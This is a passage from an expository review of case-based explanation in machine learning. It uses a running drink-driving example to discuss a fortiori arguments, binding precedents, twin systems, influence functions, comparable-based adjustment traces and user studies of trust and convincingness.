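To find Ben, KLEOR first has to find Sean, but it shows Mark only Ben. Users tend to give lower ratings to explanations that include a counterexample, but seeing Sean's case would give Mark a rough idea of how much less he would have had to drink to stay under the limit. Nugent, Doyle and Cunningham (2004) argue in *Gaining Insight through Case-Based Explanation* that people can learn from similar cases with different outcomes, because the features that differ must explain the outcomes unless the data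 are noisy. When the vote is close, Cummins and Bridge themselves think hiding the uncertainty is arguably misleading, and they suggest retrieving an explanation for each competing class.

### Features that count against the prediction

Few cases support the argument as clearly as Ben's. Cal drank less than Mark over a longer time, which strengthens the argument, but he was lighter, which weakens it. The more features a case has, the more likely it is that some of them weaken the argument. Cummins and Bridge saw an expert struggle to judge cases with 14 features. Leaving out the less important features would make a case easier to read, but users might suspect that information is being hidden from them.

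Users can also think a matching feature supports the prediction when it counts against it, as with the snack that Mark and Ben both had. McSherry's remedy was ProCon, a program that shows users which features support the prediction and which oppose it. For Mark, it might list his 10 units as supporting the prediction and his snack and three hours as opposing it. McSherry returned to the subject in *Explaining the Pros and Cons of Conclusions in CBR* (2004).

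ProCon sorts the features with naive Bayes, a statistical model that treats features as independent within each class. A feature value supports "over" if it is more common among people over the limit than among people under it. Olsson, Gillblad and colleagues explain in *Explaining Probabilistic Fault Diagnosis and Classification using Case-based Reasoning* that ProCon trains the model on all the stored cases. Each value therefore gets the same label for everyone. Nugent and Cunningham report Sørmo and Cassens's objection that ProCon may miss interactions between features.

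Blood alcohol shows how this could happen. It rises while the body absorbs the drink and then falls, and a full meal delays the peak. Suppose 80 people took a breath test, half soon after their last drink and half later. The table shows invented counts of how many were over the limit.

| | Tested soon | Tested later |
|---|---|---|
| No meal | 24 of 30 | 12 of 30 |
| Full meal | 2 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
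| Everyone | 26 of 40 | 18 of 40 |

Of the people over the limit, 41% took the test later, compared with 61% of those under it. Naive Bayes therefore counts a later test as evidence against "over". But for someone who ate a full meal, waiting tripled the chance of being over, so ProCon's list would wrongly reassure people who ate a full meal and took the test later.

Doyle's doctoral thesis, *A Knowledge-Light Mechanism for Explanation in Case-Based Reasoning*, also adds text to the case, explaining why the case suits the query and, in some situations, which aspects of it do not. This is closer to what an a fortiori argument needs. Mark's snack counts against "over", but Ben had one too and was over anyway, so it does not weaken the comparison. If only Mark had eaten, he would have a real objection.

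### When a precedent binds

Courts face a similar question when they ask whether an earlier decision settles a new case. Prakken and Ratsma, in *A top-level model of case-based argumentation for explanation*, adapt an answer from the legal theorist John Horty. Each case consists of factors that favour one side or the other. A precedent won by one side forces the same decision in a new case if the new case has every factor for that side that the precedent had, and no factor against it that the precedent lacked. If $P$ is the set of factors in the precedent, $F$ the set in the new case, $s$ the side that won and $\bar s$ its opponent, the two conditions are

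$$P^{s}\subseteq F^{s}\qquad\text{and}\qquad F^{\bar s}\subseteq P^{\bar s}$$

where a superscript picks out the factors that favour that side.

Their example is a company that accuses another of misusing its trade secrets.

| Factor | Favours | Precedent won by plaintiff | Precedent won by defendant | New case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defendant deceived the plaintiff | plaintiff | yes | no | no |
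| Defendant bribed an employee | plaintiff | no | yes | yes |
| Plaintiff took security measures | plaintiff | yes | no | yes |
| Information was available elsewhere | defendant | yes | yes | no |
| Others could reverse-engineer the product | defendant | no | no | yes |
| Plaintiff disclosed the secret to outsiders | defendant | yes | yes | yes |

The plaintiff cannot rely on the precedent in which the plaintiff won, because the new case involves no deception and others could reverse-engineer the product. The defendant cannot rely on the other precedent either, because this plaintiff took security measures and the information was not available elsewhere, so the court is free to decide either way. The disclosure to outsiders hurts the plaintiff, but it is not a relevant difference from the first precedent, because that plaintiff had also disclosed the secret and still won.

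*An Exploration into A Fortiori Case-Based Argumentation as an Interpretable Classification Approach* (Peters, Bex and Prakken, 2026) uses the version for numeric features, in which the new case must be at least as strong as the precedent on every feature. Ben's case binds Mark's by this test, so Mark is over the limit. Tom's case doesn't bind Mark's, because Mark drank for an extra hour. Liam drank the same amount as Mark in the same time and was under the limit, but he had eaten lunch, so his case doesn't bind Mark's either. If the case base contains only the drinkers from the first example, no precedent settles Mark's case. Citing Tom's case would then be an analogy, which Mark could reasonably reject.

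A binding precedent partly answers Dodge's objection that distance is a weak link between a case and a prediction, because the argument from precedent depends on the direction of each difference, not its size. A wrong prediction can still have a similar past case, but it can't have a binding precedent if the directions are right and the records are accurate and complete.

Real records rarely meet those conditions. Rory was over the limit, and his case binds Sean's because Sean weighed the same and drank more in less time, yet Sean was under the limit. Prakken and Ratsma call a case base with such a pair inconsistent. A man of 85 kg who drank 6.5 units in four and a quarter hours would have to be over the limit because of Rory's case and under it because of Sean's. One of the readings may be wrong, or the records may lack a relevant factor.

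The directions can also be wrong. Nugent and colleagues think that experts can often say which way a feature affects the outcome even when they don't understand the details. Peters and colleagues take the directions from a logistic regression, a statistical model that gives each feature one direction across the whole data set. This has the same problem as ProCon, because a later breath test would count the same way for everybody, whatever they had eaten. Prakken and Ratsma acknowledge that their model's assumption of independent factors may not always be justified.

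Binding precedents also become scarce as the number of features grows. Suppose a query has an even chance of being at least as strong as a stored case on each feature, independently of the others. With five features, one stored case in 32 would bind it, so a system with 40 cases in the right class would find one or two on average. With 14 features, only one in 16,384 would bind it, and the system would almost never find any. Even with few features, a drinker who is only just over the limit has no binding precedent if the evidence against every stored drinker who was over the limit was stronger.

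If there is no binding precedent, Prakken and Ratsma's system looks for a best precedent. A case qualifies if no other case with the same outcome has only some of its relevant differences from the new case. For Mark, that is Tom, whose only relevant difference is the extra hour. The system then presents an argument between two imaginary parties, using moves from HYPO, Rissland and Ashley's program that generated arguments about US trade secrets law. The opponent can point to the extra hour or cite Liam as a counterexample. The proponent can reply that Mark's two extra units make up for it.

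Prakken and Ratsma do not specify which features can compensate for others, and they let the proponent dismiss a difference without naming anything that compensates for it. The system can therefore defend every prediction, including the wrong ones, so a successful defence is no evidence that the prediction is right. The objections may be more useful to Mark than the verdict because they show him where the comparison is weak.

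Peters and colleagues dropped the guarantee when they used the model to make its own predictions instead of to justify another classifier's. In their version, features can compensate for others only if they are more than three times as important to a statistical classifier trained on the same data. The model then sometimes justifies neither outcome, or both, and falls back on the more common class. Peters and colleagues see the failure to justify either outcome as a possible strength, because it shows that the precedents do not settle the matter. Telling Mark this would be less persuasive than showing him Tom's reading, but it would give him a better idea of how far to trust the prediction.

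## Explaining a black-box model with past cases

Suppose a neural network, rather than a nearest-neighbour search, predicts that Mark is over the limit. Tom's reading is still evidence about drinkers, but it doesn't show how the network reached its prediction, which may depend on something Tom and Mark don't share.

If Mark only wants to know whether he can drive, it hardly matters whether the past case reflects how the network works. It matters more if he wants to know how the network would have judged him after a proper meal. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) tests language models' explanations of their own answers by having an observer guess what the model would answer to a slightly different question. The observer sees the model's original answer, with or without the explanation, and a faithful explanation should improve the guesses. Tom's case could make Mark's guess worse if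 the search chose Tom partly because he also ate a snack, but the network ignores meals. Mark might then wrongly conclude that a proper meal would have changed the prediction.

### Borrowing the model's feature weights

Nugent and Cunningham make the choice of case depend on the model by querying it. Their system can't look inside the black box, but it can get a prediction for any drinker, real or invented. It explains a prediction for Mark in four steps.

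1. Perturb: the system invents drinkers by changing one of Mark's features at a time. It adds a controlled amount of noise to a number, or swaps a category for another.
2. Label: the black box predicts a reading for each invented drinker.
3. Fit: the system fits a linear regression to these predictions, in which the invented drinkers most like Mark count most.
4. Retrieve: it uses the sizes of the regression's coefficients as feature weights, and searches the original training records for Mark's nearest neighbour.

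In the third step, the system looks for the intercept $b$ and the slopes $\beta_a$ that minimise

$$\sum_i k(X_i,Q)\Big(f(X_i)-b-\sum_a \beta_a X_{i,a}\Big)^2$$

where $f(X_i)$ is the black box's prediction for the invented drinker $X_i$, and $k$ gets smaller as $X_i$ gets further from the query $Q$. The weight of feature $a$ in the search is then $|\beta_a|$.

Blood alcohol rises and then falls, so a straight line through points on both sides of the peak could slope the wrong way for Mark. The factor $k$ gives the closest points more weight, which brings the line near the tangent at his position on the curve.

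A single set of feature weights may not suit every drinker, because a feature that matters to one person's prediction may not matter to another's. In one of Nugent and Cunningham's examples, a man has drunk nothing, and the system finds that only the amount he drank matters to his prediction. His body weight, his lunch and the length of his evening make no difference, because he has no alcohol in his blood for them to affect.

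An invented example with two features, amount and duration, shows how the weights can change which past case is nearest. Suppose the network predicts a reading of 40 for Mark. Changing the amount by one unit changes the prediction by 4, and changing the duration by one hour changes it by 1. Amounts have a range of 10 units and durations a range of 5 hours, so crossing the whole range changes the prediction by 40 for amount and by 5 for duration. Amount therefore gets eight times the weight of duration.

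| | Amount | Duration | Reading | Similarity, equal weights | Similarity, network's weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mark | 10 units | 3 hours | 40 (predicted) | | |
| Niall | 8 units | 3 hours | 33 | 0.90 | 0.82 |
| Paul | 10 units | 4.5 hours | 38 | 0.85 | 0.97 |

With equal weights, the nearest neighbour is Niall, who was under the limit, but with the network's weights it is Paul, who was over it. Paul is also a good a fortiori case, since he drank as much as Mark over a longer evening and was still over the limit. This is a coincidence, because the search uses only the size of each slope and not its direction.

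Nugent and Cunningham built their system for numeric predictions and planned to extend it to classification later, using logistic regression. Classification is harder because similar cases often get the same label. Suppose the black box only labels drinkers "over" or "under" the alcohol limit. If a drinker is far over it, all the similar cases invented to explain his result are also labelled "over", so a linear model fitted to them has slopes of zero. The method needs an output that changes gradually, such as the probability that he is over the limit.

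Even with perfect weights, the model may be wrong about the retrieved case. Paul's 38 is a breathalyser reading, and the network might have predicted 30 for him. His case would then support the prediction for Mark, but the user would not see that the network is inaccurate for drinkers like Paul.

### Twin systems

Keane and Kenny (2019), in *How Case-Based Reasoning Explains Neural Networks*, use the term "twin system" for a neural network and a case-based reasoning (CBR) system that run side by side on the same data. The network makes the predictions, and the CBR system explains them by using the network's feature weights to retrieve similar cases. If the network predicts a house's price from its size, location and number of rooms, the CBR system gives those features the same weights and retrieves similar houses with known prices. The definition excludes systems in which a network only helps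 a CBR system predict better. Of the 1,102 papers in their survey, only 34 fit the definition, and these describe 21 different systems.

According to Keane and Kenny, the explanation works only if the network is reasonably accurate and the weights reflect what it learned. The relationship between the retrieved cases and the query also must not be too complicated, and users must know enough about the subject to see it.

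The first true twins, which use past cases to explain a neural network's predictions, appeared in 1999. A Korean group measured each feature's importance by setting it to zero and recording how much the network's predictions changed across the training data, so every query used the same feature weights. Caruana and colleagues compared patients by the activations each one produced in a network that predicted deaths from pneumonia. Activations are the numbers a network computes between its input and its output.

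In a companion paper, Kenny and Keane (2019), in *Twin-Systems to Explain Artificial Neural Networks using Case-Based Reasoning*, proposed comparing contributions instead. In a linear model, a feature's contribution to the output is its weight times its value,

$$c_a=w_a x_a$$

A network has no such fixed weights, so they estimated the contributions with techniques others had developed to highlight important pixels in images. The search then compares the contributions of Mark's features with those of each stored drinker's features. The 2005 method, by contrast, applies the weights found around Mark to everyone. If a stored drinker spent the same three hours in the pub but ate a full meal, and the network treats time differently after a meal, those three hours contribute differently to the two men's predictions.

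Kenny and Keane tested the methods by measuring agreement, the share of test queries for which the twin's nearest neighbours gave the same class as the network. They chose seven data sets on which unweighted retrieval predicted relatively badly, and removed the stored cases that the network misclassified. Leaving those cases in lowered agreement but barely changed the ranking of the methods. The table gives average agreement for data sets grouped by number of classes.

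| Source of the feature weights | Three data sets with several classes | Four data sets with two classes | All seven |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.863 | 0.947 | 0.911 |
| Setting features to zero | 0.933 | 0.952 | 0.944 |
| Local regression (the 2005 method) | 0.898 | 0.960 | 0.933 |
| Contributions (best version) | 1.000 | 0.983 | 0.990 |

Local regression did slightly worse overall than a single set of weights for all queries, which counts against the argument that weights should be local. However, Kenny and Keane ran local regression using code from LIME, a later and better-known method that also fits a linear model around a query, so the original version might have performed differently. On networks that classify images, average agreement was 0.849 when comparing activations and 0.996 when comparing contributions.

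These figures are weaker evidence for the method than they appear. When there are several classes, the method calculates each case's contributions towards the class that the network predicted for it, so the network's prediction already affects the search. *Twin Systems for DeepCBR* (2021) describes finding neighbours in the same predicted class as an effect of the method. Matching the class is also an easy test to pass. A program that picked a random case from the class the network predicted would score a perfect 1. High agreement therefore doesn't establish that a twin has picked the right case, although low agreement is a good reason to reject it.

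Some of the retrieved cases are still informative. In one example, the network misread a handwritten 6 as a 0, and the twin retrieved three images of 0 that look rather like a 6. These images make the mistake understandable and might help someone notice it. Kenny and Keane describe their approach as much closer to justification than to transparency. They left user studies for future work, and later researchers carried them out with handwritten digits.

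### Similar cases and influential cases

Twin systems look for cases that the network treats alike. Another way to connect a case with a model is to ask how much the model learned from it. The influence of a record $X$ on the prediction for a query $Q$ is the difference that removing $X$ from the training data would make,

$$I(X,Q)=\ell(Q;\hat\theta_{-X})-\ell(Q;\hat\theta)$$

$\hat\theta$ is the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and $\hat\theta_{-X}$ is the parameters after training without $X$. The loss $\ell$ is low when the model assigns a high probability to the class it originally predicted for $Q$. If Tom's record has a large positive influence on Mark's prediction, a network trained without that record would assign a lower probability to Mark being over the limit.

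A stored case's similarity and influence can be very different. If 20 stored drinkers were almost identical to Mark, removing any one of them would change very little, so each would have little influence despite being an excellent match. A record unlike any other could have a large influence on many predictions.

Retraining a network once for each of 127 drinkers is feasible, but doing so for each of a million images is not. Influence functions estimate the result without retraining:

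$$I(X,Q)\approx g_Q^{\top}H^{-1}g_X$$

The gradient $g$ measures how the loss on a case responds to a small change in each parameter, and the matrix $H$ describes the curvature of the loss over all the training data. *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (2025) explains the usual way to check influence estimates, which is to train models on many random subsets of the data and add up the estimated influences of the cases in each subset. If the estimates are good, ranking the subsets by these sums should give the same order as ranking them by the retrained models' actual outputs.

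*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) retrieves the training data that a model represents most like its current input, but explicitly does not claim that those data caused the output. The retrieved data are similar to the input by the model's own measure, as long as the search uses the same internal representation that the model uses to make its prediction.

Hanawa, Yokoi and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluation of Similarity-based Explanations*, compared 14 ways of choosing a case on six data sets of images, text and tables. They used three tests:

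- Model dependence: does the ranking of cases change when a network with random parameters replaces the trained one? If it doesn't, the method is ignoring the model.
- Same class: does the chosen case belong to the class that the model predicted?
- Same subclass: the researchers merged the original classes at random into two large ones. When the model correctly puts a cat in the merged class, is the chosen case also a cat, and not a frog from the same merged class?

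The table gives the average success rates of five methods. Cosine similarity compares the directions of two lists of numbers, regardless of how large the numbers are.

| How the method chooses a case | Depends on the model | Same class | Same subclass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine similarity of the raw features | no | 0.669 | 0.621 |
| Cosine similarity of the last hidden layer | yes | 0.888 | 0.636 |
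| Influence function | yes | 0.372 | 0.309 |
| Relative influence function | yes | 0.779 | 0.659 |
| Cosine similarity of the gradients | yes | 0.996 | 0.753 |

A search on raw features, like the one that found Tom, fails the first test because its results don't depend on what the network has learned.

Influence functions did badly on the other two tests because their scores depend on the length of a case's gradient as well as its direction. A case with a cosine of 0.1 can score higher than one with a cosine of 0.9 if its gradient is 50 times as long. A few extreme cases are therefore returned as explanations for many different queries. *RelatIF* (2020) reports an experiment in which influence functions returned the same training example for every test image, and the model handled that example badly. The relative version in the table reduces the problem by favouring cases whose influence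 is specific to the query. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) likewise found that gradient cosines returned images that looked similar, while influence functions often returned outliers.

Hanawa and colleagues recommend gradient cosines, but only their first test concerns faithfulness. The other two concern plausibility, since users may lose confidence in a system that justifies "cat" by showing them a dog, even if the dog did influence the prediction. Gradient cosines also tend to favour cases with the same label as the query because of how they are calculated. The query's label here is the one the model predicted, so the method can nearly always find a case to support the prediction, even when it is wrong.

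Later work on language models has the same difficulty. *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* (2024) found that comparing internal representations was better than influence functions at tracing test examples to training examples of the same kind, on tasks involving emotions, grammar and arithmetic. But a training example of the same kind may not have affected the model's answer.

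Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, compared how 12 methods ranked training data across seven language models and five tasks. Methods that use the same kind of information, such as gradients or internal states, agreed moderately. Methods that use different kinds agreed little, and their agreement varied by task but hardly by model. Schoenegger and Roth conclude that the approaches capture notions of influence that only partly overlap. Their study doesn't establish which ranking is right, and a small classifier of drinkers may behave differently from a language model. But a designer who asks for the case that best explains the model still needs to say whether that means the case the model treats as most similar or the one it learned most from.

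One way round the problem is to predict directly from past cases. In *Obtaining Example-Based Explanations from Deep Neural Networks*, Dong, Boström and colleagues (2025) used a network only to turn each input into a list of numbers. They then classified the input from its nearest neighbours, the past cases with the most similar lists. The prediction is exactly the weighted sum of the neighbours' labels. If Mark has three equally weighted neighbours and two were over the limit, the system's output for "over" is two thirds. In their experiments, a few examples were enough to account for a prediction, and accuracy was no lower than the original network's. The method also meets Dodge's condition that the classifier should work by nearest neighbours. Mark could see which cases decided his prediction, but not why the network gave them lists similar to his.

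### Adjusting a case step by step

A faithful case still differs from the query, and the user has to judge how much the differences matter. *Comparables XAI* (Zhang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) borrows a solution from property valuation. A valuer starts with the sale prices of similar houses, called comparables, and adds or subtracts an amount for each difference from the house being valued. The system explains predictions of values such as house prices, not classes.

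Its simplest version estimates the subject's value as an average of the comparables' values, weighted by similarity:

$$\bar y_Q=\frac{\sum_c \rho_c\,y_c}{\sum_c \rho_c}$$

where $y_c$ is the actual value of comparable $c$ and $\rho_c$ is its similarity to the subject $Q$. The full version adjusts each $y_c$ before averaging.

A straight-line adjustment assumes that an extra square foot is worth the same in every house. To avoid this, Zhang and colleagues build a trace, a chain of hypothetical houses that leads from the comparable to the subject. The adjustments along it follow the predictions of the model, which need not change in a straight line. The system fits the trace to match the model's predictions while also trying to

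- change few features at each step;
- change each feature only once;
- avoid moving a feature or the price up and then down again;
- keep the price changes similar in size.

Pursuing each of these four aims makes a trace easier to read but less faithful to the model, so the researchers had to compromise.

In an example from the system's interface, the subject house is 910 square feet, and the two comparables are 1,180 and 1,400.

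| | Comparable 1 | Comparable 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Sale price | $600,000 | $710,000 |
| Adjustment for bathrooms | 0 | +$3,100 |
| Adjustment for living area | −$76,800 | −$98,700 |
| Adjustment for condition | +$2,800 | 0 |
| Adjustment for distance to downtown | +$44,800 | +$47,900 |
| Adjusted price (rounded) | $570,700 | $662,300 |
| Weight | 46% | 54% |

The estimate is 0.46 × 570,700 + 0.54 × 662,300, or about $620,200. Without adjustments it would have been $659,400.

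The first comparable is only 0.05 miles further from downtown than the subject, yet the trace adds $44,800 for the difference. A valuer would surely question that adjustment, which would not have been visible if the comparable had been shown unadjusted. A trace can therefore expose odd behaviour as well as make a prediction more convincing.

The example is not very faithful to the model, however. The model predicted $504,600 for the subject, far below the $620,200 estimate that is supposed to explain that prediction. The gap arises partly because both comparables sold for more than the model predicted, and partly because the adjustments are too small. The model's prediction for the subject was $49,800 lower than its prediction for the first comparable, but the adjustments lower that comparable's price by only $29,300. The $620,200 estimate combines actual sale prices with adjustments derived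 from the model. It could be a better estimate than the model's, but it doesn't explain how the model arrived at $504,600.

Zhang and colleagues compared traces with three simpler explanations: comparables alone, comparables with a linear regression fitted across them, and comparables with straight-line adjustments based on LIME. Their first tests involved no users and covered data on house prices, salaries, energy use, drug sensitivity and crop yields. On house prices, they varied the number of comparables from one to eight. Traces came closest to both the actual values and the model's predictions, and their adjusted comparables differed least from one another. Straight-line adjustments came second, and the regression did about as badly as comparables alone. The other data sets showed similar trends. The house-price model's own predictions were off by $107,800 on average, so an explanation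 that matches them closely can still be far from the actual price.

They then watched 25 students think aloud while each used two or three of the explanations. With comparables alone, some students relied on just the nearest one or two. The interface also showed the model's error on each comparable, and one student saw that the model had undervalued all of them and so raised their own estimate. This addresses the problem with Paul's case, because users can see where the model fails on the cases that support its prediction. Several students found the traces overwhelming. One was convinced after a few practice cases and then felt too lazy to open the full traces, which suggests that seeing a few detailed explanations can persuade people to stop checking them.

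The main study had 330 online participants, who estimated either house prices or salaries. Each person saw one of the four kinds of explanation, with one to four comparables at a time. They gave a range that they were 90% confident contained the actual value, and the researchers took its midpoint as their estimate. People who saw traces made smaller errors than the other groups (p < 0.0001) and gave narrower ranges (p = 0.0008). Because a narrow range can still miss the actual value, the researchers also calculated how probable that value was according to each person's range, and people who saw traces also did best on this measure (p < 0.0001). People did better with two comparables than with one, but their errors grew again from three comparables to four.

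Traces led to better estimates but did not get significantly higher ratings for helpfulness or ease of use. This is the reverse of the danger in the hypothetical experiment with 100 drink-driving predictions, where trust rose and decisions got worse.

The reason the estimates improved is less clear. All the participants could see the system's combined estimate, which was itself more accurate with traces. A person who copied it would have done better without understanding anything, and one student in the earlier study described following the adjusted price after checking that the adjustments went in a sensible direction. Every group also had comparables, so the study didn't test whether comparables are better than the output alone.

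Finally, the researchers interviewed five property professionals with three to seven years of valuation experience. The professionals liked changing one feature at a time, which matched how they worked, but didn't mind if adjustments went up and then down. One objected that the hypothetical houses had no market prices, so basing each adjustment on the last could add to the uncertainty. Only the starting point of a trace is real, which is a serious weakness in a case-based explanation because its main advantage is supposed to be that it rests on real events.

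Zhang and colleagues suggest using class probabilities to adapt the method to classifiers, but did not test this. Suppose a network gives Tom a 70% probability of being over the limit. Mark's two extra units might add 25 percentage points and his extra hour might subtract 12, which gives Mark a probability of 83%. A trace from Liam, who matched Mark except for his lunch, might start at 40% and gain 43 points when the lunch becomes a snack. The second trace crosses the decision boundary, so Mark can see from it that the network's classification depends on what he ate.

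The system can adjust a house's actual sale price, but it can't adjust Tom's actual outcome in the same way, because he was simply over the limit and adding 25 points to a certainty makes no sense. So the trace has to start from the network's probability for Tom, without using his actual reading. Averaging several traces also becomes pointless, because every fully faithful trace that starts from the network's own probability ends at its probability for Mark. For drink-driving, a designer could instead train the model to predict readings, adjust Tom's 39 in steps and compare the result with the limit of 36. This isn't possible where the outcome is only a label, such as whether a borrower repaid a loan, because there is no measurement to adjust.

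## What people say: ratings of conviction, trust and fairness

Few researchers have shown people past cases and asked whether they find them convincing. In a selective survey of 16 projects on explaining the decisions of case-based reasoning systems, Gates and Leake found only five that had tested their explanations on people. One of the five had two participants and another had 11. The same group at Trinity College Dublin ran the two studies that used the drink-driving problem.

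### Cases against rules

Cunningham and colleagues ran the earlier of the two Dublin studies, which Gates and Leake believe was the first of its kind. Thirty-seven people saw predictions about drinkers' blood alcohol, supported by a past case, a rule or nothing, and rated how convincing they were. Cases scored significantly better than rules. Twenty years later, Gates and colleagues described the advantage as decisive.

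Later researchers have often cited this result, so it matters whether the comparison was fair to the rules. A rule can do worse than a case for reasons that have little to do with its being a rule. Doyle's thesis, *A Knowledge-Light Mechanism for Explanation in Case-Based Reasoning*, notes that rule-based explanations can be complicated and confuse users, and a long rule might do worse simply because it is long. A short rule, like the one about 7 units and a snack, is at a disadvantage because it gives a generalisation without the evidence behind it, while Tom's case is itself a piece of evidence.

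The comparison would be fairer if the rule stated how often it held, such as "Of the 20 men who drank more than 7 units and ate no more than a snack, 18 were over the limit." Tom is at most one of those 20 men, so Mark would learn more from the rule than from Tom's case. O'Keefe and Hoeken found that more evidence is fairly dependably more persuasive, which is a reason to expect such a rule to do well. If people still rated Tom's case higher, a preference for concrete examples would be a much more likely explanation.

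Case-based explanations also suit drink-driving unusually well, because most adults know enough about drinking to judge whether Tom is a good match for Mark. Novices in a less familiar subject might prefer a rule.

Silva, Schrum and colleagues (2022) made a larger comparison in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, with 286 people recruited online. Participants read short passages about imaginary people and answered a multiple-choice question about each, such as what the person would do next. A virtual assistant suggested an answer, and nine of its 14 suggestions in the main part of the study were right. Each participant saw one of seven kinds of explanation, or none. The case-based explanation consisted of three short earlier scenarios with their answers. The explanation closest to a rule was a decision tree, a flow chart with three true-or-false checks that led to the answer.

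Afterwards, the participants filled in an established trust questionnaire and a new 30-question survey about how well they could follow and use the explanations. Silva and colleagues call the total score on the survey "explainability". The table gives the averages for five of the eight groups, with standard deviations in brackets. The counterfactual explanation described how the passage would have to change for the second most likely answer to be right.

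| Explanation | Trust | Explainability |
|---|---|---|
| Past cases | 66.2 (7.5) | 172 (18.3) |
| Counterfactual | 64.7 (10.5) | 177 (24.2) |
| None | 63.1 (12.1) | 158 (35.3) |
| Probability of each answer | 61.3 (7.9) | 145 (42.3) |
| Decision tree | 61.0 (10.4) | 164 (34.7) |

The past-cases group had the highest average trust rating of the eight groups, but none of the differences in trust was significant. On explainability, the probabilities scored significantly lower than every other kind of explanation, and counterfactuals scored significantly higher than no explanation. Past cases did not score significantly higher on explainability than either decision trees or no explanation.

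That isn't good evidence that they are equal. The gap in trust between past cases and decision trees is 5.2 points, a little over half a standard deviation, which would matter if it were real. But there were only about 36 people per group, and eight groups make 28 possible pairs to compare, so the study could easily have missed a difference of that size. It neither confirms nor contradicts the Dublin result.

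The explanations may also have been better than a real system could produce, because the researchers wrote them by hand and improved them in pilot studies instead of relying on a similarity measure to find well-matched past cases. When the assistant was wrong, the explanation still supported its answer. The instructions described a different assistant for each question, so the trust scores reflect trust in a series of assistants rather than in one that people had got to know.

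### Notes of caution

The second Dublin study asked what happens when a system admits to doubts. Nugent, Cunningham and Doyle (2005), in *The Best Way to Instil Confidence is by Being Right*, designed a system that adds three things to a past case:

- text explaining how the case differs from the query and how the differences affect the prediction;
- a measure of how confident the system is that the prediction is right;
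- a case with the opposite outcome, if that confidence is below a threshold.

For Mark, the text might explain how his two extra units and extra hour affect the comparison with Tom. If the prediction were uncertain, the system would add Liam's case and point out the lunch.

Nugent and colleagues had twelve people try the system in what they call a preliminary evaluation. They concluded that being right is important and that caveats appeared to damage users' confidence.

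The study had only 12 participants, which limits what it can show, and its design makes the second conclusion hard to interpret. The system shows a warning only with uncertain predictions. These are presumably wrong more often and rest on weaker evidence, so people might have doubted them without any warning. To isolate the warning's effect, researchers would have to show some people an uncertain prediction with the warning and others the same prediction without it.

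When caveats lower users' confidence, the drop may be appropriate rather than damaging. Suppose a system makes 100 predictions and attaches a caveat to 20 of them. Of the 80 without a caveat, 76 are right (95%), and of the 20 with one, 12 are right (60%). Users should be less confident about the 20. The caveats do harm only if they make users doubt the other 80 as well or dismiss the 20 altogether. A designer who looked only at average confidence would remove the caveats, and users would then have no way to tell the two groups apart.

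### Showing the opposite case

Gates and colleagues assumed that a system would explain its predictions with past cases, and asked how it should present them. They recruited 110 people and analysed the answers of the 89 who completed every trial correctly. Most were young and well educated, and about 90% had a STEM background.

Everyone saw predictions about the same 12 drinkers. The researchers chose drinkers for whom about half of the predictions would be wrong, and did not tell participants which half. They presented the past case in four ways, and each participant saw each of these three times:

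- the nearest neighbour alone;
- the nearest neighbour with a table of its similarities to and differences from the query;
- the nearest neighbour with the same comparison in words;
- the nearest neighbour with the nearest unlike neighbour.

Participants rated convincingness, trust and what Gates and colleagues call goodness, which is whether the explanation gave them good information for assessing the system's decision making. Adding comparisons to the nearest neighbour made no significant difference to the ratings, and adding the nearest unlike neighbour lowered them, although the researchers had expected the extra information to raise them. The table shows how many points higher the other three presentations scored than the one with the nearest unlike neighbour on the five-point scale, after adjusting for whether the prediction was right and how similar the case was to the query.

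| Presentation | Goodness | Convincingness | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbour alone | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.26 |
| With comparison in a table | 0.38 | 0.36 | 0.30 |
| With comparison in words | 0.37 | 0.26 | 0.26 |

All nine differences were significant but modest. Depending on the measure and the group, 12% to 43% of participants rated the presentation with the nearest unlike neighbour higher than the comparison presentation.

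These drinkers were either over the limit or under it, so whenever the system was wrong, the nearest unlike neighbour belonged to the correct class. In about half of the trials, it therefore hinted at the right answer, and a careful participant had good reason to find the explanation less convincing. Lower ratings here are not enough reason for designers to leave the nearest unlike neighbour out.

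The average rating doesn't show whether this happened. In the invented figures below, adding the nearest unlike neighbour lowers average convincingness by 0.3 points in both scenarios.

| | Right predictions | Wrong predictions | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbour alone | 3.9 | 3.9 | 3.9 |
| With the opposite case, scenario A | 3.6 | 3.6 | 3.6 |
| With the opposite case, scenario B | 3.9 | 3.3 | 3.6 |

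In scenario A the opposite case only makes people more sceptical, while in scenario B it helps them tell right predictions from wrong ones, which is what an explanation should do. Gates and colleagues adjusted for whether predictions were right, but did not report the effect of the opposite case separately for right and wrong predictions. They mention an earlier study of a hospital system for bronchiolitis, in which such cases had little effect overall but were useful when people thought a recommendation was wrong. That result looks more like scenario B. Gates and colleagues also suspect that experts in a more complex subject would make better use of the opposite case, because it helps to locate the decision boundary.

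All three ratings depended on whether the prediction was right, and convincingness and trust also depended on how similar the past case was. Gates and colleagues think wrong predictions and poor matches probably lowered the ratings, but say they can't be sure. If they are right, people don't accept a case merely because it is real, and Aoife's case would convince Mark less than Tom's would. However, the study compared right and wrong predictions using about six drinkers for each, and the two groups may have differed in other ways. Participants may also have spotted some mistakes from what they already knew about alcohol. Every participant saw past cases, so the study can't show whether the cases helped them spot mistakes, or whether cases are more convincing than rules or a bare output.

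The researchers also varied how participants gave the system information. Some entered all the details at once, while others answered one question at a time as the system narrowed its search. Those who answered one question at a time did not find the result significantly more convincing. Ratings also did not change significantly as people saw more examples of the same presentation.

I think the oddest result is that the average scores were all between 3.4 and 4.2 out of 5, including those for trust in the system's future decisions, even though the system was right only about half the time. The question had two possible answers, so tossing a coin would have done as well. Participants never learned whether a prediction was right, so they had little chance to find this out. Their ratings measure how dependable the system seemed, which in this study had little to do with how often it was right.

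### Judging whether a decision is fair

Case-based explanations have done worse when researchers have asked about fairness. In *'It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage'*, Binns, Van Kleek and colleagues (2018) described fictional decisions by computer systems about loans, promotions, car insurance, overbooked flights and frozen bank accounts, all of which went against the person concerned. In one, an insurer refuses its cheapest rate to Sarah, who is 35, drives 800 miles a month and occasionally speeds. The case-based explanation describes Claire, a similar customer who had an accident the following year.

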